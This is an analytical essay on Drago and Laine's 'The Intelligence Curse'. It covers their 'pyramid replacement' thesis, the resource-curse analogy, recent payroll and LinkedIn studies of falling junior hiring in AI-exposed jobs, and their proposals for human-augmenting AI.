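# Pyramid replacement and human-augmenting AI in Drago and Laine's "The Intelligence Curse"

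## What is pyramid replacement, and why do Drago and Laine fear it?

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) use the term "pyramid replacement" for a process they expect inside large companies, in which artificial intelligence (AI) takes over the work of the most junior staff first, and then the work of each level above them. Companies first hire fewer people and later lay people off. Drago and Laine see this as the start of something worse, which they call the intelligence curse. Once AI replaces human labor as the source of income, they argue, governments and companies lose their main reason to invest in people.

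The series has seven chapters, appeared online in April 2025, and grew out of two blog posts. On 28 December 2024 Laine, writing as L Rudolf L (2024), published *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, which argued that AI able to replace human labor would entrench existing powers and give society less reason to care about people. Soon afterwards Drago published *The Intelligence Curse*, which supplied the comparison with oil states and the name, later used as the series title.

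According to MATS, a fellowship program for AI safety research, Drago studied history and politics at Oxford, managed local election campaigns in North Carolina and led work on AI governance and economics at BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organization. Laine previously did AI safety research, some of it at MATS. They founded Workshop Labs, which built AI models fitted to individual users. It has since joined Thinking Machines, another AI company, where both now work. They have therefore had a commercial stake in the kind of remedy they recommend.

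Drago and Laine use OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". A system meets this definition if it does most paid work better than people do, whether or not it thinks as they do.

Drago and Laine distinguish augmentation, in which AI makes a worker more productive but the worker is still needed, from automation, in which AI does the work without the worker. They illustrate the difference with the laptop. Laptops made companies' analysts more productive, but companies still needed the analysts because nobody could give a laptop a task in plain English and walk away.

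### Why the juniors go first

A large white-collar firm has many juniors, fewer managers and a handful of executives. When people in the upper levels retire or find other jobs, the firm fills many of the gaps by promotion. This leaves openings at the bottom, so every year the firm recruits at universities, takes on interns and gives the newcomers its simplest tasks, which teach them how the firm works.

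Drago noted in his earlier post that firms hire juniors both to do this year's routine work and to have people who can replace today's senior staff in twenty years. An AI system that does the routine work removes only the first reason. A firm that stops hiring juniors also gives up its own future managers, which makes sense only if its leaders expect AI to do the managers' work by then, or don't look that far ahead.

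Drago and Laine ask the reader to imagine running such a firm in 2030. An AI laboratory releases a system that does any task 20% faster and 10% better than the firm's juniors. Using it to do one junior's work costs $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than employing the junior. A cautious chief executive tries the system alongside the staff for a year and finds that human involvement slows it down and makes the results worse. Rival firms can make the same saving, so an executive who keeps the juniors out of loyalty loses business to those who replace them.

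Much of the argument depends on the detail about slowing down, which Drago and Laine assume without argument. If an analyst working with AI still outperformed AI working alone, the firm would have reason to keep analysts, though perhaps not many. Drago and Laine also allow that the system could let the best analyst do the work of ten. That would augment the one analyst, but up to nine others would lose their jobs unless the firm found more work to do.

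From this starting point they trace six stages.

| Stage | What happens to the staff | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The firm hires fewer entry-level employees | AI agents produce entry-level work at a much lower cost than people |
| 2 | Entry-level hiring ends and junior hiring shrinks fast | New systems take direction better and run longer without help; the firm promotes people and leaves their old posts empty |
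| 3 | The entry-level staff are gone, and AI begins to affect management | Agents do better when juniors do not interrupt them; a recession or a bad quarter gives the firm an occasion for layoffs |
| 4 | AI performs almost every role | AI can do all the firm's medium-length tasks; shareholders want the savings that competitors already have |
| 5 | Only the top executives remain | AI does all the intellectual work, and does it better without senior managers |
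| 6 | No human staff remain | The board concludes that AI makes strategic decisions better than the executives do |

Drago and Laine expect a slow start because of how they think companies will respond to the first capable agents. A firm can ignore the agents, fire everyone, or stop recruiting and adopt the agents gradually. Drago and Laine think that firms which ignore the agents will fall behind, and that firms which fire everyone will suffer from the glitches of a new product. They therefore expect most firms to adopt the agents gradually, which avoids bad publicity and lets ordinary turnover shrink the workforce.

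A firm that stops hiring can lose about half its junior staff in three years without dismissing anyone. Suppose it has 100 juniors, 20% of whom are promoted or leave each year (these numbers are illustrative, not Drago and Laine's). With no hiring, 80 remain after one year, 64 after two and 51 after three. Layoff statistics would not capture this decline, because the people who lose out never worked there.

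Drago and Laine call the sixth stage the most speculative part of their account. They expect only a few firms to reach it, and think long-range planning, taste and local knowledge might keep human chief executives ahead of AI for years.

Drago and Laine also caution that regulation, skeptical investors or managers, unions, high running costs and weak competition could slow the process. So could a long period without a recession, since firms would then lack an occasion for layoffs. Automation would also move up the pyramid unevenly. Software engineers are easier to automate than many colleagues of the same rank, so Drago and Laine suggest picturing a separate pyramid for each function in the company. Work that takes a long time to plan and carry out should take longer to automate. So should work whose quality is hard to judge objectively, because developers have trouble training AI on it.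 Some industries depend on prestige, signaling and soft skills, which helps senior people who deal with clients but probably not new recruits.

The model of replacement "from the bottom upward" covers medium and large white-collar firms, and it holds only where junior tasks are the easiest to automate. It leaves out small businesses, which hire less predictably and have fewer workers with narrowly defined tasks. Drago discussed manual work in a podcast interview, released as the Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025) and as The Cognitive Revolution's *Confronting the Intelligence Curse*. He said he was less familiar with blue-collar companies, but described them as flatter, with many people doing a similar job, so capable robots might displace most of them at once. The interviewer, Gus Docker, replied that software for scheduling and invoicing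 may replace the supervisors of manual workers before any robot replaces the workers.

### From lost jobs to lost power

Economists often respond to such forecasts by pointing out that earlier technologies eventually raised wages. Drago replied in the interview that earlier machines left people their main advantage, the ability to think and then act in the world, whereas AI companies are trying to build systems that can do everything a person can. Drago and Laine also cite economic models in which wages fall sharply as automation nears completion. They worry as much about people losing bargaining power as about falling wages.

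Laine's part of the argument is about capital, meaning things like factories, data centers and software, and the money that pays for them. Excellent work is surprisingly hard to buy today because talent is rare, investors without talent of their own struggle to recognize it, and the best people often care more about their craft than about the offer. AI removes these obstacles. Anyone who can pay for the chips can run copies of the same AI, one as good as a star researcher, and the copies won't insist on their own artistic vision. Wealth then turns into results more directly than before, and people who have only their work to offer have nothing left to trade.

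In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, Laine asked why states treat their people well. Enlightenment ideas and the wealth to pay for help are part of the answer, but Laine emphasized a neglected reason: since the industrial revolution, states have needed skilled workers, efficient markets and a prosperous middle class to compete with each other. People can also force a government to listen by striking in an important industry or threatening a coup, because its power depends on the cooperation of at least some of the population. If AI runs both the economy and the army, the government no longer needs that cooperation.

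"The Intelligence Curse" gives two reasons why powerful organizations look after ordinary people. People generate taxes or profits, and they affect whether those in charge stay in power, through votes or the threat of revolt. A government that relies on income tax benefits from providing schools, roads and honest courts. A technology company that needs programmers pays them high salaries and offers perks such as laundry service. The intelligence curse is the loss of the first reason, which then weakens the second.

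To the common reply that people will always want human teachers, Drago and Laine answer that parents will, but a state with no use for educated workers has no economic reason to fund the school. Another reply is that governments could support everyone, as they already support pensioners. When Docker raised this, Drago answered that pensioners worked for some forty years and paid into the system, and that older people in the United States won better treatment through the unrest and worker bargaining around the New Deal. A population that never works would depend on the next election for its income. Drago and Laine are similarly doubtful about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, because much of the tax for it would have to come from AI companies, and a state that taxed them heavily could fall behind its rivals.

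The two posts that preceded the joint series differ on how bad the result would be. Drago expected mass poverty by default. Laine wrote that, given strong enough AI, material comfort need not be the problem, and worried more about a society in which nobody without inherited wealth could rise. The joint series includes both outcomes. Its best case is a society like Norway but richer, more unequal and far more static, and its worse cases include a permanent aristocracy. An argument that mass poverty won't happen therefore addresses only part of the fear, which also includes a comfortable population without any leverage.

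### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine cite rentier states as evidence that incentives work this way. These states get most of their income from a resource and little from taxing their people's work. The resource curse is the idea, much disputed among scholars, that such states tend to serve their citizens worse than states with diverse economies do. A government that can sell oil needs enough workers, roads and ports to get the oil out, but better schools add nothing to its income.

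According to the series, the Democratic Republic of Congo has untapped minerals worth more than $24 trillion, yet in 2024 an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day. Norway, the exception, has an oil fund of over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each inhabitant, and ranks near the top of the world in human development. Drago and Laine's explanation is that Norway had a stable democracy and a capable, honest civil service before it found oil. They cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but states that were already fairly democratic did not.

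When the series appeared, one online commenter objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show anything, and that the textbook story doesn't come close to proving that good institutions made the difference. The revenue figures in the series strengthen this objection. Norway draws about 30% of state revenue from oil, and Congo draws about a third from mining, so the two countries should have fared similarly if dependence on resource income were enough to cause the harm.

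Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a fairer comparison, which Drago and Laine take from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, kept the same autocrat for decades, and earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed in abject poverty while the president's circle kept the money.

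Eibl and Hertog expect oil-rich rulers to neglect their people when nothing threatens them, and to build welfare states when revolt is a real danger. The comparison with oil states supports the claim that resource income frees a ruler to neglect people, but it also shows that rulers can use this freedom very differently. Drago and Laine accept this but give three reasons to still worry. The incentive to neglect people remains, a ruler who buys off the public can return to repression, and AI surveillance and cheap drones could make revolt hopeless. The third reason is the most important, and it is a forecast about policing and war more than about economics.

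Drago answered doubts about the resource curse with passages from three scholars. Terry Lynn Karl argued in 1997 that a state's source of revenue shapes what kind of state it becomes. Frederick Cooper described oil as a "spigot economy", in which little labor is necessary and whoever controls the tap collects the rent. Miguel Centeno showed how income from guano, a fertilizer, let Peru's government do without modern taxation in the nineteenth century, and how nitrates let Chile's state grow without confronting inequality. These passages make the mechanism credible but do not show how often it leads to a bad end. Karl herself also held that Venezuela was a fairly stable democracy for decades because of its oil, as Smith and Waldner recount in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*.

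Smith and Waldner review the research on whether oil harms democracy and find that many researchers have concluded it does. Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that greater reliance on oil was associated with less democracy. Ellis Goldberg, Erik Wibbels and Eric Mvukiyehe studied oil and coal states within the United States, where private firms own the industry, and still found that resource income was associated with lower taxes and less competitive elections for governor. Their study is especially relevant to AI, whose profits would also go to private companies in rich democracies.

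Even so, Smith and Waldner conclude that the political curse, so far as it exists, is overwhelmingly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They no longer find it once they correct for the sample bias created by small principalities that survived there as separate states. Oil may even have helped new democracies last in some regions and periods. The economic version of the curse is also disputed. Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse?*, denies that past experience in the United States, Australia, Chile or Norway shows that more oil and gas must crowd out manufacturing.

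Smith and Waldner study democracy, while Drago and Laine's main claim is about investment in people. A government can invest in its people without being democratic. Oman, an autocracy on the Arabian Peninsula, is the series' example of a country whose ruler did spend on the public. The research therefore supports a weaker lesson than the word "curse" suggests. Income that does not depend on the population loosens one constraint on those in power, but what they do next depends on the institutions and threats already in place.

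Drago has said that AI resembles oil in the incentives it creates, but would not literally behave like a resource. One critic replied that an oil field keeps its value whatever its owner does, while an AI company must keep spending to stay ahead of competitors, so it cannot simply live on rent. Drago partly concedes this. In the interview that The Cognitive Revolution rebroadcast, he said that cheap AI from many suppliers is necessary but not sufficient for breaking the curse.

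Other differences make the AI case look worse. Oil can run out, which is one reason Saudi Arabia is trying to diversify, and an oil state still needs people for nearly everything except its revenue. Drago and Laine infer that the intelligence curse would be stronger than the resource curse. No oil state provides a test of this prediction, since none has been able to do without its people's work. Drago and Laine say a sign that the curse is taking hold would be government budgets coming to depend on AI companies as Norway's or Saudi Arabia's depends on oil. In 2022, by comparison, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average revenue of OECD countries, a group of mostly rich economies.

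In Drago and Laine's view, countries have broken the resource curse in two ways, through institutions good enough to share the income and through an economy diverse enough to need people. Their three-part program for AI draws on both. "Avert" means building defenses against AI catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics and cyberattacks, so that fear of them does not become a reason to centralize control of AI. "Diffuse" means spreading AI among ordinary people, at first as tools that augment their work and later as systems they own and direct. "Democratize" means tying institutions more closely to the public, so that they keep serving it even when they have economic incentives not to.

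## Is AI removing jobs from the bottom of firms upward?

Pyramid replacement is the first step in Drago and Laine's argument and the easiest to check, since it should show up in data on payrolls and job advertisements. When the series appeared in April 2025, they had little of this data and relied on AI's test scores, two press reports and economists' work on wages.

### The evidence in the series

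AI test scores had risen fast. The best models solved 4.4% of a set of real programming problems in 2023 and 49% by the start of 2025. On multiple-choice science questions meant to be too hard for anyone without a PhD in the field, models went from little better than guessing in mid-2023 to better than the experts by the end of 2024. Drago and Laine also corrected OpenAI's well-known claim that GPT-4 scored in the 90th percentile of people taking the American bar exam, because a fairer comparison put it between the 48th and the 69th. Scores like these can show a firm that AI handles certain tasks, but not how much of a junior's week those tasks fill or how much checking the output needs.

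Drago and Laine wrote that AI was already shrinking analyst classes and triggering layoffs, citing one New York Times article and one BBC article. Two news articles can't establish a trend, and layoff announcements are an unreliable guide to why companies cut jobs. According to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, some layoffs blamed on AI seem to come from companies that want to free up cash for AI investment or that hired too many people during the pandemic.

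For wages, the series draws on a model by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which AI gradually takes over the tasks that only people can do. Wages plummet in the scenario that Drago and Laine reproduce. In another scenario, the share of tasks that only people can do falls sharply and then levels off, and wages drop but later recover. The outcome therefore depends on whether some tasks remain that AI can't do, which is disputed.

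Matthew Barnett, writing for the research group Epoch AI, described three ways in which AI could lower wages:

- AI could add so much labor that capital becomes the scarce input. Each extra worker, human or machine, would then add less, and more of the income would go to the owners of capital.
- Land and other inputs in fixed supply could take a growing share of output. This happened before industrialization, when wages stayed near subsistence.
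- People have to eat, and nobody can make the brain more efficient. AI has no such limits, so competition from it could push wages below what a person can live on.

Barnett guessed a roughly one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence before 2045, and two in three before 2125. The first figure includes some optimism that technology will keep complementing human work after AGI. These are one person's judgments about the whole economy, and neither they nor Korinek and Suh's model can be used to tell which employees a firm would stop needing first.

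If pyramid replacement is happening, junior staff should become scarcer relative to senior staff in firms that adopt AI, hiring should fall before dismissals rise, and job losses should later reach people higher up. Two research teams published large studies of junior employment in August 2025, four months after the series appeared, and both have since revised their work.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

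In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analyzed records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. They ranked occupations by how far language models could automate their tasks and divided them into five groups, from least to most exposed.

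Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

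The shortfall came from reduced hiring, as Drago and Laine would expect. Young people in the most exposed occupations left their jobs less often than before, and their rate of leaving fell at least as much as it did in the least exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not find widespread job losses. Employment across all ages grew by about 4% in the most exposed group, compared with 6% in the whole sample. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large fall in their employment has little effect on the total.

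They also looked at how people use AI in each occupation, using Anthropic's classification of conversations with its Claude models. A conversation counts as automating if, for example, the user hands over a task, and as complementary if the user is learning something or checking work. The table shows the change in employment associated with one standard deviation more of each kind of use, a typical difference between occupations. These estimates hold the other kind of use and total use constant.

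| Age | More automating use | More complementary use |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8% | +1.6% |
| 26–30 | −3.6% | +1.0% |
| 31–34 | −1.7% | +1.4% |
| 35–40 | −1.4% | +0.4% |
| 41–49 | −0.8% | +2.4% |
| 50+ | −0.6% | +1.5% |

In the automating column, only the figures for the two youngest groups differ clearly from zero. In the complementary column, the figure for ages 41 to 49 differs clearly from zero, and the figure for people over 50 differs less clearly. With newer usage data, the youngest group's figure is −8.4%. The pattern supports the distinction between automation and augmentation that Drago and Laine rely on, but the categories describe only conversations with Claude. AI can complement the person typing and still eliminate a colleague's job, as with the analyst who learns to do the work of ten.

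The age pattern may exist because AI is good at codified knowledge, found in textbooks and written procedures, but worse at tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice. Recent graduates have mostly codified knowledge. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that depend on codified knowledge, but this difference is no longer statistically clear once Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation.

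Young people have done well as home health aides, a job in which AI can do little of the work. As of October 2026, the youngest aides had larger employment gains than any other age group, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates these results monthly.

### Inside firms that adopt AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues know each worker's age and occupation but not their rank, and ADP does not identify the firms, so they can't tell which ones adopted AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, come closer to measuring the pyramid that Drago and Laine describe. In a version revised in May 2026, they use LinkedIn résumés from about 65 million people at more than 280,000 American firms. They count a firm as an adopter if it advertised at least one job for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March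 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, which was under 4% of the firms, but they had about 16% of the employees.

Junior employment moved in parallel at firms that adopted AI and at other firms from 2015 to 2022. It began falling at the adopters in early 2023, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment had grown faster at the adopters since 2015 and continued to do so. Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared juniors with seniors in the same firm and quarter, which removes the effect of anything that hit the whole firm, and again found a drop of about 9%. Most of the drop came from reduced hiring. Juniors at the adopters left less often, and promotions rose slightly.

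Hosseini and Lichtinger then checked what the remaining junior jobs involve. In adopters' advertisements for junior posts, the tasks most exposed to AI became rarer after ChatGPT's release, by an estimated 15 to 17 percentage points more than the least exposed tasks, although this estimate is only marginally significant. Advertisements for senior posts had no similar pattern. Hosseini and Lichtinger also found no sign that firms had started giving juniors tasks that used to belong to seniors, as firms might have done if AI mainly helped juniors work above their level.

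The decline in this study began within months of ChatGPT's release. That is surprisingly early for automation, and it fits poorly with Drago and Laine's account, in which cheap AI agents set off the hiring cuts. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped filling jobs they thought AI would soon do. They can't test this directly, but point out that the decline could prove temporary if firms expected too much of AI. Their data end in early 2025, so they can't show what happened as the systems improved.

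A comparison between firms also can't measure the effect on junior employment across the economy, because some juniors whom adopters didn't hire may have found work elsewhere.

### The national picture

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, uses government records to compare industries within each state. In the most AI-exposed fifth of industries, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. Their employment stayed stable in less exposed industries. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because it is measured as a share of total employment, which had shrunk.

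The decline appears smaller in survey data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their payroll data with the American Community Survey, a large government household survey. From 2022 to 2024, the gap in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed occupations was 13.2 percentage points in the payroll data and only 2.2 in the survey, too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the difference comes from education, health and public administration, and part of it may reflect a change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey. In professional services, information and finance, the white-collar industries that pyramid replacement is mainly about, the gap was 23.1 points in the payroll data and 21.3 in the survey.

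The largest headline number came in November 2026 from the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. They estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its earlier growth would predict (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the missing jobs came from employers not hiring, rather than from layoffs. RAISE US works with companies that sell AI, including Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*).

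The 1.5 million is the gap between actual employment, about 31.9 million, and the 33.4 million the economy would have reached on its 2005–2019 path. It therefore includes the effects of anything that has slowed white-collar hiring since 2019, and the researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The total also doesn't separate juniors from seniors, so a smaller finding in the same report is more useful here. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while in the broader economy it hardly changed.

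The fall in white-collar employment can be consistent with the growth that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in exposed occupations, because their main sample contains only firms that survived the whole period. Most of these firms were fairly large, and their employment grew faster than employment in the country as a whole.

### Other explanations

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and higher rates discourage hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the gap between young workers in the occupations most and least exposed to AI narrowed only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. Their measure of sensitivity may miss some of the effect on office work, because it mostly reflects how rates affect industries that produce goods. Tucker estimates that monetary policy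 could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment. Higher rates do not explain why hiring fell so quickly in the industries most exposed to AI.

The pandemic boom explains more. Exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020, and young workers' employment in them rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed occupations. It has since fallen by about 30 points. Roughly the first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom and had happened by November 2022. The other 17 took young workers' relative employment below its pre-pandemic level. Excluding technology firms, which notoriously overhired, makes little difference. Still, Frank and colleagues found in 2026 that jobs exposed to AI had begun to deteriorate before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT can't have caused that early deterioration.

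Education is harder to rule out. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the share of workers with degrees, the gap falls from 18 points to 9. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may do the kind of work a degree prepares people for, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. These explanations are difficult to separate because exposed occupations employ so many graduates. In the least exposed fifth of occupations, graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation's workforce.

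Occupations exposed to AI also did worse among jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. This is evidence against offshoring or remote work, which some observers blame for weak junior hiring, because on-site jobs can't simply be moved abroad. However, Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring weakened considerably once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could with payroll records, and the link remained. The results probably differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements instead.

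AI could also reduce hiring without doing anyone's work. Ullrich, an economist interviewed by S&P Global (2025), doubted that AI was replacing many jobs yet, but thought that companies' spending on AI might be displacing hiring. Shapero (2026), LinkedIn's chief operating officer, attributed global hiring's nearly 20% drop from its pre-pandemic level largely to the economy, and credited AI with 1.3 million new roles. LinkedIn sells recruitment services and belongs to Microsoft, so it has an interest in an optimistic account.

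The most direct challenge to the thesis comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard found that early-career employment also fell, but that firms adopting AI mostly rearranged tasks and did not cut staff. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's American data, by contrast, the firms where junior employment fell were the ones that adopted AI. If the Danish pattern is more typical, something other than adoption must explain much of the decline. The 2025 work of the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, is easier to reconcile with the other studies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite it as finding no widespread decline in jobs exposed to AI, and they found none either.

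It is still unclear how much AI has contributed. In *No Widespread Displacement*, a summary of their latest revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write that they can't yet say definitively whether AI is causing the changes, and that their estimates from comparisons within firms have become more sensitive to choices of method. The best evidence that AI plays a role is that the gap kept widening after interest rates peaked and is largest where people use AI to automate. Interest rates, education and remote work would not obviously produce that combination.

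### Will firms need juniors again?

Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, called the idea of replacing junior employees with AI "the dumbest thing I've ever heard", arguing that ten years later nobody at the firm would have learned anything.

Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, built a model of this problem. Each firm has a fixed number of tasks. Seniors get through more of them than juniors do, and juniors learn by working until they qualify as seniors. In the long run, the number of juniors who qualify must equal the number of seniors who leave, which gives:

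juniors per senior = share of seniors who leave ÷ (share of juniors who stay × share of juniors who learn enough)

If 10% of seniors and 20% of juniors leave each year, and 10% of the remaining juniors learn enough to move up, a firm needs 125 juniors for every 100 seniors (these numbers are illustrative). This ratio doesn't depend on productivity, so AI that makes people more productive may change the firm's size but not, in the long run, its shape. Faster learning would change the shape. If AI doubled the share of juniors who learn enough each year, the firm would need only about 63 juniors per 100 seniors, and the pyramid would become a diamond with most people in the middle.

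Junior hiring can swing up and down before a firm reaches the new balance. When AI suddenly makes everyone more productive, the existing seniors can do most of the work, and the firm freezes junior hiring. A few years later it is short of seniors and hires a surge of juniors, who eventually leave it with too many seniors. Friebel and colleagues call the people who look for a first job during the freeze a "lost cohort", while the next cohort benefits from the shortage.

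In this model, AI makes people better at their tasks but never does a task alone, so firms always need human seniors. Drago and Laine expect AI to take the senior jobs too, leaving firms no reason to resume hiring juniors. Both accounts begin with a hiring freeze, so the decline in junior hiring since 2022 is consistent with both. A recovery in junior hiring while AI kept improving would be evidence against Drago and Laine's account. The gap in the payroll data was still widening by June 2026, but a shortage of seniors may take longer than three and a half years to develop.

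### How far up the pyramid?

The data fit the first of the six stages, in which firms hire fewer entry-level employees and dismiss few people. There are also hints of the second stage, as the firms that adopted AI in Hosseini and Lichtinger's study promoted slightly more juniors and hired fewer to replace them. But the second stage requires entry-level hiring to end, and so far it has only shrunk.

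There is much weaker evidence of the third stage, when layoffs clear out the entry level and AI starts to affect management. Hyman and colleagues found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs in California. In the payroll data, however, departures fell, and employment of experienced workers in exposed occupations held steady or grew. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no break in senior employment through early 2025.

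The closest evidence of an upward movement concerns people aged 26 to 30. At firms in the payroll data since 2021, their employment grew 7.4 percentage points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones. At firms with records back to 2018, the gap was 4.8 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even a clear gap at this age wouldn't mean that AI was replacing the next layer of jobs. Someone who wasn't hired at 23 in 2023 was 26 by 2026, so the shortage will move into older age groups as the missing recruits age. To detect pyramid replacement above the entry level, researchers would need to find firms losing experienced people, or leaving their posts empty, faster than the earlier hiring freeze can explain.

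## How is human-augmenting AI meant to keep people needed?

Drago and Laine propose to counter pyramid replacement by changing what AI developers build. If people can supply something that companies and governments need, they argue, those organizations will keep investing in people out of self-interest. Diffuse aims to keep people needed in this way, with one goal for the years when people working with AI still outperform AI alone and another for afterward.

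In the short term, Drago and Laine want tools that complement workers. The longer firms need people, the more time people have to earn money, learn skills and start businesses that use AI. Voters and legislators also get more time to respond. They especially fear a society that realizes automation is happening and goes through it within one election cycle. Drago and Laine compare this with Russia's "shock therapy" of the 1990s, when a rapid economic transition let a few oligarchs take over the country's resources.

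Drago and Laine admit that augmentation is temporary, and they expect few people to compete with AI at the work itself in the long term. People would then delegate work, own the systems that do it and decide what the systems are for. Each person would have AI agents aligned to their own goals, judgment and knowledge, whereas most alignment research aims at general human values or a company's policy. People would keep what their agents earned and pay income tax on it. The state would then lose revenue whenever people did badly, which would give it a reason to look after them.

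The plan depends on people owning something by the time nobody will pay for their labor. Drago and Laine concede that augmentation may make this harder for many, because AI tools could widen the lead of the most talented. They think states and companies would still have reason to educate everyone, even if they needed only a few outstanding people, since nobody knows in advance who those will be. But they also expect more inequality, which would increase the need for redistribution.

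### Tools that need a user

Drago and Laine think developers put too much effort into humanlike agents that replace workers. They want more work on other forms of AI, such as advisers, search systems and prediction markets.

Drago and Laine also propose splitting an agent's job between AI and people. An agent needs goals, an understanding of its situation, a plan, and the ability to carry the plan out. For example, AI could analyze a market and draft three plans, while a person sets the goal, picks a plan and deals with the exceptions. That person keeps some bargaining power because the work stops without them. They compare the role to that of a chief executive, who matters to a company even if somebody on the staff is better at each of the executive's tasks.

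In Drago and Laine's story of the firm in 2030, the juniors lose their jobs because they slow the AI down and make its results worse. Better interfaces are meant to fix this. If people could see at a glance what an AI system was doing and redirect it within seconds, keeping them involved would do less harm to speed and quality. They suggest augmented reality displays and, later, noninvasive brain-computer interfaces. They acknowledge that brain interfaces could let governments read minds, but expect privacy technology and good laws to make them beneficial overall.

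### The argument from local knowledge

Faster interfaces help only if people have something to contribute. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society*, argue that they do, building on the economist Friedrich Hayek. Hayek held that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among individuals, often in incomplete and contradictory pieces. A resident may know something a large corporation doesn't, such as that the neighbors all want a coffee shop on their street. In a market, the resident can open the shop without first explaining the opportunity to a planner.

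Much of this knowledge is tacit, so little of it appears in AI training text. Language models also tend toward a bland average of what is online. Drago and Laine think a single AI system that ran the economy would need cameras on every corner, microphones on every person and perhaps probes in every brain. Even then, planning the economy would be computationally hard, and people would resist the surveillance. They conclude that tacit knowledge is the best foundation for keeping people relevant, and that AI should help each person use and expand their own tacit knowledge.

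This is a good argument against one central planner, but it is weaker against many separate AI systems. A firm could give an AI agent access to its meetings, messages and customers, and the agent could learn what the firm's employees know. Knowledge would remain scattered, as Hayek said, but machines would hold some of it. The inefficiency of centralization would also not be enough to prevent it. Drago and Laine note that someone could use superintelligence to take over the world without being able to manage it well, as many governments have mismanaged their territory.

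The argument also applies least to new graduates, whom pyramid replacement hits first. They have little tacit knowledge, and they normally acquire it in the kind of job that firms have begun to cut.

### Who owns the model, the data and the hardware

If AI can learn local knowledge, it matters a great deal who owns the resulting model. Suppose a builder fine-tunes an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, in this case twenty years of estimates and site notes. A builder who owns the model can use it to take on more work, but an employer who owns it can keep the model and dismiss the builder. Drago and Laine therefore want fine-tuning to become easy enough for individuals and small businesses to do.

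Drago and Laine apply the same reasoning to data. Once AI can analyze anything cheaply, the advantage passes to whoever can legally and physically supply the data. They want people to collect and store their own data, process it with open-weight models so that it doesn't reach an AI company, and keep it off the public internet while it is still valuable. People could also sell data in marketplaces, as long as they don't sell a lasting advantage for too little. In robotics, factories that hold the training data for their own tasks could keep some independence from large AI companies, although a breakthrough in general-purpose robot learning would end that independence.

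Open-weight models let people use AI without the developer's continuing permission. Many companies can host the same model and compete on price, and the developer can't take back downloaded copies. But people still depend on some developer to publish a good model. Distributed training would reduce this dependence by letting groups with computers in different places train a model together. Drago and Laine give the company Prime Intellect as an example.

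Someone also has to run the model. Drago and Laine hope that every home will eventually have a powerful graphics processor (GPU), much as almost everyone now owns a computer in the form of a phone. They do not think this is practical yet, because data centers have a large cost advantage. To produce each token (a word or part of one), a chip must read from memory the parts of the model it is using. A data center can read them once for many customers' requests, while a home computer reads them for one person.

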